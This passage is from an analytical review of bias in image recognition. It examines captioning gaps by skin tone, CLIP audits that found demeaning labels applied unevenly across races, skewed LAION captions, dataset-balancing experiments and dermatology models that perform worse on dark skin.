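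The two percentages in the table are the probability that a classifier, given one caption from each group, ranks them correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column shows how much more positive the captions were for lighter-skinned people, in hundredths of a point on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Captions by | Told apart by overall meaning | Told apart by common words | Gap in positive tone |
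|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9% | 61.8% | 1.5 |
| Three older systems | 52.2–55.8% | 62.8–65.9% | 0.3–1.0 |
| Three newer systems | 54.0–56.3% | 64.4–68.0% | 0.6–1.0 |

The machines wrote blander captions than people did, so the differences in meaning and tone shrank, while the difference in word choice grew slightly. One newer system, for example, used "road" more for darker-skinned people and "street" more for lighter-skinned people in similar scenes. This difference is harmless in itself, but the same mechanism could attach a loaded word to one group. Because the matching masked the people, it couldn't ensure that they wore similar clothes or were doing similar things.

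Zhao and colleagues warn that bias is growing as captioning systems advance, but the evidence is mixed. The three newer systems, available by 2021, did somewhat worse on word choice, but the margins of error overlap. All three also scored 2 to 3 points higher for pictures of lighter-skinned people on a measure called CIDEr, but so did one of the older systems. CIDEr gives higher scores to captions that use the same words as the human ones, so a caption can lose points for departing from the annotators' habits. A measure that checks whether the caption names the right objects and attributes showed no noticeable gap.

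The clearest warning comes from one newer system, which used racial or cultural terms for 14 images. The other five systems never used racial terms. For 10 of the 14 images, no human caption had used such terms, so the system was applying them itself rather than repeating what someone had written about the picture. It described one street scene as focused on "a mexican restaurant" when the picture showed a farmers' market. Fourteen captions are too few to establish a trend.

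### Weddings and household objects

A classifier can also learn one culture's idea of what a thing looks like. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern et al., 2017) traced where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection, came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country could be identified came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

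Crowdworkers in Hyderabad were asked to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. Another classifier, trained on Open Images, was consistently confident in identifying bridegrooms from the United States and Australia but much less so for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the misclassified pictures had most influenced the classifier's answer, and the maps highlighted the face in every case they examined. Such maps are only a rough guide, and the number of cases is unknown, so this doesn't show that the classifier was reacting to race. But it is a reason not to assume that the embroidered clothing confused the classifier.

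Under-representation explains the bridegroom errors well. Indian weddings were scarce in the training data, and few people would dispute that the men in the Hyderabad pictures are bridegrooms, so adding such pictures with that label should help. The case for an embedded norm is that the scarcity came from how the images were collected. ImageNet's creators started with English nouns and search engines, and those searches tend to return pictures that fit one idea of a groom. They also translated their searches into several languages, but the skew remained.

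Retraining on many more pictures from the same searches would help distinguish between these explanations, but Shankar and colleagues didn't try it. If the errors persisted, developers would have to change how they search.

Household objects raise a different problem, because people can disagree about the label itself. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial services and one publicly trained model on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's income. It counted an answer as correct if any of the system's first five guesses matched the label. The results are broken down by income and country, not race. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points higher for pictures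 from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

Some of the errors were plain mistakes, such as when most of the services identified a bar of soap in Nepal as food. But Dollar Street labels some items by their use, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show pots and pans that a poor family uses to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it recognized the object. Training it on more of these pictures would improve its score by teaching it to label pots as refrigerators. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the choice to label by use, and a larger sample can't show whether that choice is right.

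*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) later investigated the causes of the gap on Dollar Street. Annotators compared about 14,000 of the dataset's images with three typical examples of each object and recorded differences in features such as pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. These comparisons can distinguish awkward photographs from unfamiliar objects, but someone still has to decide which three examples are typical.

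*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a way to relabel the Dollar Street photographs with both an object's name and its function. A picture of a straw mat once labelled only "bed" now also has the labels "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping". Both projects reuse the Dollar Street photographs, so neither is an independent check on the original finding.

### Associations that survive balancing

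If a classifier links cooking with women because most of the cooks in its training pictures are women, the obvious remedy is to show equal numbers of men and women cooking. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this remedy for gender, using objects in the COCO dataset and activities in the imSitu dataset.

They trained a second program, which they called an attacker, to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman without seeing it. In one version, the attacker saw only the correct labels, such as "handbag" or "skateboard", with random mistakes added to match the classifier's accuracy. In the other, it saw the classifier's output. The difference is the amplification:

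amplification = attacker's accuracy from the output − attacker's accuracy from the labels

| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, unbalanced | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, unbalanced | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

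After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but the classifier's output still contained some. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on things in the images that nobody had labelled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear with women more often than with men. A classifier that treats a child as a clue to cooking will then predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking.

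Two features of the experiment make the amplification hard to interpret. The attacker used yes-or-no labels in one version and the classifier's numerical scores in the other. Scores are more detailed, so they can reveal more about a picture even without any amplification. Balancing also cut COCO's training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, which made the classifier less accurate. It is safer to conclude that balancing the labels left plenty of information about gender in the output. Whether that information would harm anyone depends on how the errors are distributed, which the measure doesn't show.

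In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to identify gender in COCO images after removing more and more of each picture. Given a random picture of a man and one of a woman, a classifier could still tell which was which 70.8% of the time when a rectangle covered the person. With only each picture's average colour, the figure was 58.0%, perhaps because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. Women also tended to appear larger and standing still, while men appeared smaller and in action. These patterns reflect how people take and choose pictures, and including equal numbers of men and women doesn't remove them.

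The equivalent clues for skin colour seem weaker. When Zhao and colleagues masked the outlines of the people in COCO, a classifier ranked pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people correctly only 55.4% of the time. The figure for gender was 79.6% in a similar test by Meister and colleagues. The comparison is rough because COCO has far fewer pictures of darker-skinned people to learn from, but it is a reason not to assume that the gender results apply as strongly to race.

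### Could better sampling and finer labels fix this?

A defender of the data explanation can reply that balancing failed only because it was incomplete, and that a norm in the labels is just another gap in the data that engineers can fill. If children are the hidden clue, researchers can label and balance them too. If annotators misjudge expressions, researchers can record muscle movements. If "bed" is ambiguous, they can record what the object is and what it is for.

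Chen and Joo's results support the reply, since correcting the labels removed nearly all of the gap in "happy" predictions. Their approach works where annotators' judgements can be compared with an outside measure, such as a muscle detector, which is easier to check than a judgement about someone's mood.

However, the number of pictures needed to balance every feature rises quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features and two groups give 2,048 combinations. At 3,000 pictures for each, the number Chen and Joo used, a balanced dataset would need about six million pictures. With 20 features, it would need more than six billion. Engineers need to balance only the features that affect the task but, as Hooker pointed out, they have to know in advance which those are.

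Meister and colleagues argue that removing every clue to gender is infeasible, and that trying to can destroy information the classifier needs. When they examined a method that hides such clues, 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background. They recommend reporting results for each group and using methods that take group differences into account, such as training separate classifiers for different groups. DeVries and colleagues suggest sampling pictures by geography and training with words from several languages, but they doubt this would be enough and think classifiers will also need to learn new categories from only a few examples.

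Better sampling can't fix a category when nothing visible in a picture could make the label correct. A perfectly balanced set of pictures labelled "loser" would still insult people, only equally across groups, so the remedy is to delete the category. Finer labels help with objects such as the straw mat, but someone has to write them. For *Culture Affordance Atlas*, the language model GPT-4o described what objects are for across all 270 Dollar Street labels, so the new standard depends partly on what that model learned from its training data.

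## What do models pick up from web pictures and their captions?

The annotators of ImageNet and COCO followed instructions. CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of web captions, most of which people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling shoes, reporting a trial or mocking a stranger. Nobody chooses the categories in advance, so a model can learn any habit in how people describe one another.

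### How CLIP sorts pictures

CLIP has two parts, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for text. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The program takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts both parts so that each picture's embedding moves closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions in the batch. After enough batches, the embeddings of cat pictures lie near the embedding of "a photo of a cat", although nobody gave the program a list of animals.

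To classify a picture, a user writes down some labels. CLIP measures the similarity between the picture's embedding and each label's, on a scale from −1 to 1, and converts the results into scores. A typical formula is

score for a label = e^(100 × its similarity) / sum of e^(100 × similarity) over all the labels

Suppose a picture of a young cat has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.23 with "a photo of a dog". The scores are 88% and 12%, so a small lead in similarity becomes a large lead in score. If the user adds "a photo of a kitten", with a similarity of 0.27, "kitten" scores 87% and "cat" drops to 12%, although the picture and the model haven't changed. The scores always add up to 100%, so a label ranks first even when none fits.

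### The first audit

In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues tested whether the model would assign demeaning labels to faces. Most of them worked at OpenAI, which built CLIP. They gave the model 10,000 faces from the FairFace dataset and 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen labels named a race and gender, and the other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

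| Perceived race | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the faces, and to Black faces at about three times that rate. These labels are wrong as well as insulting, so either under-represented training data or embedded cultural norms could explain them, as with Google Photos.

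The crime labels have no right answer, and CLIP gave them to white faces more often than to Black ones. A stereotype of Black people as criminals would not predict that, but the list of labels may explain it. COCO's captioners mentioned race far more often for Black people than for white people. If web captions show the same pattern, CLIP will have learned to match Black faces with labels that say "Black" more strongly than it matches white faces with labels that say "white". It would then be more likely to give a white face some other label, such as a crime label. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this.

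Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the list of labels matters. CLIP often gave children and teenagers non-human or crime-related labels, so the researchers added a 22nd label, "child". The share of 10- to 19-year-olds who received one of the offensive labels fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. A developer could add such a label without collecting any pictures. The researchers reported the effect by age but not by race.

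The cut-off for displaying a label also affects which associations a user sees. In one test, CLIP scored a list of 300 occupations as labels for portraits of members of the US Congress. The labels that scored above 4% were mostly sensible, such as "lawmaker". With the cut-off at 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The lower cut-off revealed associations that were already in the model.

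### Five times as many captions

If these labels came from a shortage of pictures, training on a much larger collection should help. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, with CLIP models trained on a collection of two billion from the same organisation. It audited 14 publicly available models, but only three designs among them had versions trained on each collection.

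Birhane and colleagues tested the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people in the portraits chose their own racial category, and all wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression under the same lighting. The researchers gave the models the seven offensive labels from the OpenAI audit and added a neutral one, "human being". The table shows how often the models labelled men "criminal". The two small models are the same size but divide a picture into squares of different widths.

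| Model | Training pairs | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 16-pixel squares | 400 million | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| Small, 16-pixel squares | 2 billion | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| Small, 32-pixel squares | 400 million | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| Small, 32-pixel squares | 2 billion | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| Large | 400 million | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
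| Large | 2 billion | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

The main finding of Birhane and colleagues is that more data raised the rates at which the large model labelled Black and Latino men as criminals, by 65 and 69 percentage points respectively, while the rates fell in the small models. The falls they quote, of 20 and 47 points, come only from the small model that uses 32-pixel squares. In the other small model, the rates fell by 40 and 46 points.

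The rates for Black and white men moved in the same direction in every model, so the gap between them is a better measure of racial bias than the rates themselves. The gap widened from 4 to 16 points in the large model and from 10 to 46 points in the small model with 32-pixel squares, even though that small model used "criminal" less often for everyone. In the third model, the gap narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23 points. Five times as much data therefore didn't remove the association in any of the three models.

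The large model's jump is also less dramatic than it looks, because the model mostly switched from one accusatory label to another. For Black men, the score for "criminal" rose by 63 points while the score for "suspicious person" fell by 65, and the score for "human being" rose by one. Some of the largest drops in the "human being" score were for white women (56 points) and Latina women (41 points), while the score for Asian men rose by 50.

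Birhane and colleagues also write that larger training sets made models less likely to confuse people with apes, but their results don't support this. The scores for "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" were close to zero in every model they tested, so there was almost nothing to reduce. The largest change they plot for any of these labels is a drop of 1.8 points for one group in one model. Elsewhere they state that the models labelled people with the non-human classes instead of "human being", which contradicts the same scores.

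### What a choice among eight words can show

A model that has to pick one of eight labels, seven of them offensive, will often pick an offensive one unless "human being" fits very well. That label may fit poorly because people seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". They write "man", "woman" or a name. A plain portrait of an unsmiling person facing the camera also resembles a police photograph, which could raise the score for "criminal" whoever is pictured. The rates in the table therefore don't show how often a model would describe someone as a criminal if it had ordinary words to choose from. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changing the labels or replacing "human being" with a synonym could easily flip the results.

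The differences between groups are harder to dismiss, because the shirt, lighting and available labels were the same for everyone. In all three designs, after training on either collection, the rate was higher for Black men than for white men. Something about the faces, hair or beards made the difference. In a preliminary check, Birhane and colleagues noticed that "criminal" scores varied with measurements such as face width and cheekbone prominence, so the models may have been responding partly to features that vary within each race as well as between races.

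The two collections differed in more than size. The organisation behind them used an existing CLIP model to discard pictures whose captions matched poorly, and it lowered the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger one. According to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), hateful content in the captions also increased as the collection grew. Training settings such as batch size may have differed too, and with so few matched models, chance could account for some of the contrast between large and small ones.

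### Labelling people as animals

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a far longer list of labels and found a much more alarming result. The researchers took faces from about 26,000 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The models could choose from the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories plus "people" and "face". The researchers marked 20 of the categories as harmful: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". They counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's five best-scoring labels were among those 20.

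On average, 72.9% of the results for people with the darkest skin, type VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, were harmful, compared with 21.6% for people with lighter skin. BLIP-2, a later model with additional training in captioning, had lower rates of 44.5% and 6.7%, but the ratio between them was higher. It did better than CLIP on standard tests of matching pictures with text, so progress on those tests had not reduced the relative gap between the groups.

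The counting rule inflates these rates. Only two of the labels were meant for people in general, so even if a model ranked "people" and "face" first, other labels had to fill the remaining three of its top five places. The pictures were tightly cropped faces, which left little clothing or background to name, and most of the remaining categories with a face are animals. If monkeys filled those three places, the result would count as harmful. But the rule applied equally to everyone, so it doesn't explain why dark-skinned people received these labels so much more often.

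Either scarce training data or cultural norms could produce these results, so we can't tell from them which is to blame. Face masks sharply reduced the harmful labels in every model, which suggests the models relied on the mouth and nose as well as skin colour. For 245 people, about 4.4% of the total, every video gave a harmful result, so a single bad frame doesn't explain those cases.

The three audits found non-human labels at rates from almost zero to nearly three-quarters for some groups. They tested different models, but much of that range probably comes from differences in their label lists. Any single percentage for how often CLIP labels people as animals depends on both the model and the list.

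### What the captions pair with each group

Researchers have to look at the training data to find out whether such associations come from the captions. OpenAI has kept the original CLIP's training data private, but LAION-400M is public. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in all the LAION-400M image-caption pairs they could still download, about 376 million.

Girrbach and colleagues used a detection program to find 200 million people who appeared large enough in the pictures to examine. To label their perceived race, they searched the captions for words connected with each of seven groups, such as country names, and had three general-purpose models judge a sample of seven million pictures. They kept only the pictures on which all three models agreed, trained a classifier on a selection of these, and used it to label everyone else.

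White people made up about 28% of the total, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The classifier marked the race of more than half of the people as unclear, so white people were a majority of those it assigned a race. This is a large representation bias if the target is equal shares.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. For each group they calculated

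change = (share of people in crime-captioned pictures / share of people in all pictures) − 1

A group that makes up 10% of the collection and 15% of the crime-captioned pictures has a change of +50%.

| Perceived group | Change in crime-captioned pictures |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

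Crime words accompanied pictures of Black people about 1.9 times as often as they accompanied pictures of white people (1.51 versus 0.78). For Middle Eastern people, the ratio is about 3.9. The collection still has about twice as many crime-captioned pictures of white people as of Black people, because it has so many more pictures of white people overall. Adding more pictures of Black people from the same websites would not change these rates.

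A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a lawyer or an actor in a police drama rather than a criminal. The figure for Middle Eastern people also needs some caution, because the classifier learned from pictures that the researchers found through captions. If many came from news reports about war, the classifier may have learned to treat soldiers and rubble as signs that someone is Middle Eastern, which would inflate the link with violence. Human judges often disagreed about which people were white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

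The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with a program that rates words as positive or negative, and left out neutral captions. For Middle Eastern people, 40% of the remaining captions were negative, the highest share of any group. The share was 33% for men of all groups and 21% for women.

The pictures also differed between groups. Girrbach and colleagues used a model to write a new description of each person, then looked for topics that were unusually common in each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, basketball and injuries for Black men, and work and Buddhism for Southeast Asian men. The topics for white people included ageing, pregnancy, flowers and surfing. The model has its own biases, so its descriptions aren't neutral evidence, but they suggest that correcting the original captions would leave part of the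 pattern in place, because photographers and editors had already chosen how to show people from each group.

### From the captions to the model

A skewed collection is a plausible source of a model's associations, but the two might still fail to match. Girrbach and colleagues checked the match for gender, one word at a time. For each of about 2,600 words for occupations, social roles and traits, they counted how often it appeared in the captions of pictures that showed only women or only men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the same collection associated the word with each gender:

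model's lean = (average similarity to women's pictures − average similarity to men's pictures) / spread of the similarities

When Girrbach and colleagues plotted one against the other, a straight line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in a typical CLIP model, depending on the test pictures. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the line accounted for 63% and 64% of the variation. Those versions had learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

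The overall figure of 60–70% given earlier comes from these results. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. The relationship is still a correlation, because a word's lean in the captions may coincide with other factors, such as the settings in which photographers portray men and women. The unexplained part may come from amplification during training, errors in the labels, or indirect links, in which a word acquires a lean from other words that often appear near it.

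The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few captions paired the tested words with people who weren't white. Suppose a word appears in the captions of 100 pictures, and Black people make up 14% of those to whom the classifier assigned a race. The word would appear with about 14 Black people, and chance alone could move that share by seven points in either direction. Under-representation has therefore made it harder to measure the other possible cause of bias, embedded cultural norms. Girrbach and colleagues suggest training models on rebalanced data to test race properly.

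In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured racial and gender bias in three multilingual versions of CLIP across ten languages. The developers of two of these models had replaced CLIP's text encoder but kept its image encoder, so any change in associations should come from the new text encoder. Al Sahili and colleagues report that racial and gender skews often grew, and that they varied widely between languages.

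That is a promising design, but the numbers are hard to use. The prompts for crime named the group, as in "Black man criminal", so a Black face could match the prompt because of the words "Black man" alone. The measure also divides the difference between two groups by one group's average similarity, which gives enormous values when that similarity is near zero. The text and tables are also inconsistent about which figures are for race and which are for gender.

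### A hundred times as many captions

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of quantity much more cleanly than the comparison of the two LAION collections did. They gathered 100 billion image-caption pairs and drew random samples of one billion and ten billion from them. A random sample has nearly the same shares and associations as the whole, so the three collections differed almost only in size. All the models were trained on the same total number of examples, so training on the smaller collections repeated each pair several times.

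The larger collection narrowed the accuracy gaps between richer and poorer homes and between regions of the world. It did not change representation bias or association bias, which Wang and colleagues measured for gender and occupation. These results are what we would expect if under-represented data and cultural norms both contribute to bias.

The extra data substantially improved results on pictures from a wide range of countries. After seeing ten examples from each country, a model trained on the full collection correctly named the country of origin for 41.7% of Dollar Street's household photographs, compared with 35.9% for a model trained on ten billion image-caption pairs. The extra data made little difference on standard Western-oriented tests. The study didn't examine race, but its reasoning isn't specific to gender. If crime words accompany pictures of one racial group more often in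 every sample, a larger sample shouldn't weaken the link.

### Balancing the captions

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models to test the effects of balancing the training data, again for perceived gender only. Their method weights each image-caption pair and discards about a tenth of the collection, so that men and women appear equally often and neither is linked with particular occupations. It checks both the picture and the caption for signs of gender and occupation, because the association can appear in either.

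Each model was trained on a billion image-caption pairs in two stages, one on the original data and one on the balanced data. The researchers varied which stage came first and how long it lasted. Representation bias depended mostly on which data came last. Using balanced data for the final 10% of training corrected most of the model's tendency to guess "man" for pictures that gave no clue to gender, while using the original data for the final 10% largely undid the benefit of earlier balanced training.

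Association bias, by contrast, fell gradually as the balanced share of training rose, whichever stage came first. This may be because a default guess is a single tendency that a short correction can shift, while associations are spread over thousands of words and the scenes that go with them. Developers who want to weaken these associations would have to use balanced data from the start, which is much more expensive than briefly correcting a finished model.

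Some association remained even after balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested a related model, SigLIP, by showing it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which showed, for example, a nurse. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between the two choices was 38.8 percentage points on FairFace pictures, so the model picked one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing reduced the gap to 29.9 points, which lowered that share to about 65%. On two other sets of pictures, balancing removed 12% and 28% of the gap.

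The remaining links may come from things that nobody balanced, such as the machinery in a pilot's cockpit, just as they may have come from children in the cooking pictures. The researchers therefore tried to separate gender from a list of such things, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

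Balancing did not make the models noticeably worse at recognizing men and women. They got better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, partly because balancing removed many pictures of people. With cleaner data and the SigLIP design, the balanced model did slightly better on both tasks.

Google DeepMind has since used the method in a released model. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias for gender fell from 35.5% in the earlier SigLIP to 7.3% in a new model of the same size. This means the old model chose "man" for about 86% of random pictures and the new one for about 57%, assuming its bias was still toward "man". Other parts of the training also changed, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. The paper gives no result for association bias, and gaps by income and region barely improved.

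None of these studies includes an equivalent set of experiments for race, which would be harder to run. Balancing two perceived genders meant losing a tenth of the collection. Removing the association between seven racial groups and crime words would require reliable labels for race and enough pictures of each group in every context, and LAION-400M has neither.

### Which collections make models more biased?

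Another approach is to compare the many CLIP models that already exist. Ghate and colleagues examined 131 of them, trained on 26 datasets, to see which features of a model predict its bias. They measured how strongly each model associates two groups with pleasantness:

effect = (average lean of group A − average lean of group B) / spread of the leans

An item's lean is its average similarity to pleasant words or pictures minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The tests compared European Americans with African Americans, women with men and young people with old people. For reference, they also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

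The choice of training dataset was the strongest predictor of the effect. The model's design, its number of parameters and the size of the dataset had no statistically significant influence. This agrees with the experiments on quantity and supports the view that the content of the pictures and captions matters more than their number.

For race, the direction of the effect depended on the kind of test. On average, models associated pleasantness more with European Americans than with African Americans when the test compared names with words, names with pictures, or faces with pictures. When it compared faces with words, the average effect reversed. That comparison is the closest to what CLIP does when it labels a photograph, and the result seems to conflict with the "criminal" scores of Black men. Both can be true, since a model can associate a group with many pleasant words and also with "criminal",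 but the reversal suggests that "racial bias in CLIP" is not a single quantity.

Ghate and colleagues also found that models trained on carefully filtered data tended to have larger effects. The largest effects were in models trained on collections from a data filtering network, a program that keeps only pairs in which the caption seems to describe the picture well. The smallest were associated with older, smaller collections, including one whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with "person". Ghate and colleagues hypothesize that removing names eliminates one way for a model to learn social associations.

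The bias estimate for each dataset pools all the tests, including those on flowers and insects. A better model will separate flowers from insects more sharply, and the calculation counts that as a larger bias. So the result for filtered data can't be read as a measure of racism.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on questions with correct answers and recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. One test asked whether people in CelebA portraits had blond hair, and blond men were usually the group with the lowest accuracy. The other asked models to identify types of car against misleading backgrounds. Models trained on larger and better-filtered collections did best. Among models trained on about two billion picture-caption pairs, average accuracy on the worst group of cars was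 78.7% with a filtered collection and 54.1% with an unfiltered one.

By comparison, model size was a poor predictor of accuracy on the worst-scoring group. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average slightly less accurate on the worst-scoring group of portraits and about four percentage points less accurate on the worst-scoring group of cars.

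A collection from the data filtering network had the highest score in the hair-colour test, 86.2%, and models trained on the same family of collections had the largest effects in the tests by Ghate and colleagues. Filtering might explain both results if it makes captions more informative. A model trained on more accurate captions would get better at recognizing blond men, who are rare, and would also learn more of whatever the captions imply about people. Neither study tested that explanation directly, and the hair-colour results concern gender rather than race.

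The filters may add to the problem. Many developers use an existing CLIP model to decide which captions match their pictures. If that model already links a group with crime, a caption that repeats the link will score as a better match and be more likely to be kept. In a related finding, Wang and colleagues showed that filtering with CLIP made their collection less culturally diverse, and the loss was still significant when they started from 100 billion pairs.

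## What does medical imaging show, where the answer can be checked?

In medicine, researchers can often check whether a label is right, whereas nobody can tell from a portrait whether CLIP was right to label it "criminal". A dermatologist may judge from a photograph that a mole is harmless, while a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, shows that it is cancer. Patients can also report what a scan's official grade leaves out, such as how much a knee hurts. With such evidence, researchers can measure errors in the labels separately from errors in the model.

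### Skin cancer and the biopsy

Many dermatology datasets lack that evidence. Fitzpatrick17k contains about 17,000 pictures from two online atlases of skin disease. Trained non-experts labelled skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the number of patients is unknown, according to *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026). Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) report in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* that the origin of the dataset's diagnoses is unclear and that no biopsies confirm its cancers. A model that repeated the atlases' mistakes would therefore score well on the dataset.

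Daneshjou and colleagues therefore built a smaller collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, from lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. It has 656 photographs, including 208 of people with Fitzpatrick types I or II and 207 with types V or VI. They checked each patient's type against notes from an in-person visit, which avoids some of the problems of rating skin from a photograph alone. For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. Picture quality didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

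They tested three models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm is available online. They built DeepDerm to imitate a well-known earlier model and trained it on pictures from several sources. The third model was trained on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin.

The table gives each model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

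| Judge | Original test | All lesions, light skin | All lesions, dark skin | Common conditions, light skin | Common conditions, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | Not applicable | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three models did worse on dark skin than on light skin when all lesions were included. Even on light skin, they did much worse than in their original tests, probably in part because doctors had found every lesion in the new collection suspicious enough to biopsy.

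The gap for all lesions combines the effects of skin tone and rarity. Uncommon conditions made up 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin but only 7 of the 49 on light skin, because the researchers accepted a related diagnosis when they couldn't find an exact match. Among common conditions alone, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, while the other two models kept gaps of 0.09 and 0.13. ModelDerm's training data came from white and Asian patients, and the other two models' data came mostly from white patients. This pattern fits the under-representation explanation, but it rests on only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

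Two of the models also missed a larger share of cancers on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% of them on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. Both models also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. DeepDerm wrongly flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin. It was therefore more likely to classify a lesion as benign if the skin was dark, and a lower threshold for dark skin would have detected more cancers. The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because AUC doesn't depend on it and was also lower for dark skin. The HAM10000 model classified nearly every lesion as benign at its original threshold, and detected only 2% of cancers on light skin and 6% on dark skin.

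### What retraining fixed

The main evidence for under-representation comes from further training. Daneshjou and colleagues trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model on 60% of the new pictures, fewer than 400 in all, about 125 of them of dark skin. They used another 20% to choose the best version of each model and tested it on the rest. Averaged over 20 random splits, the further training closed the gap between light and dark skin. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77.

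However, besides dark skin, those pictures also introduced uncommon diseases, the clinics' own cameras and labels confirmed by biopsy. The study did not run a comparison that trained on the same number of new pictures of light skin, which would have shown how much the dark skin mattered. The earlier *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) notes that DeepDerm's training data already included pictures from the same sites, so differences between clinics are a less likely cause of the model's original gap.

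Mislabelled cancers are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer in HAM10000, yet the model trained on it had the widest gap of the three. Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups, and the gap remained. They took this as further evidence that the data lacked variety, although they had grouped the images by source, not by skin tone.

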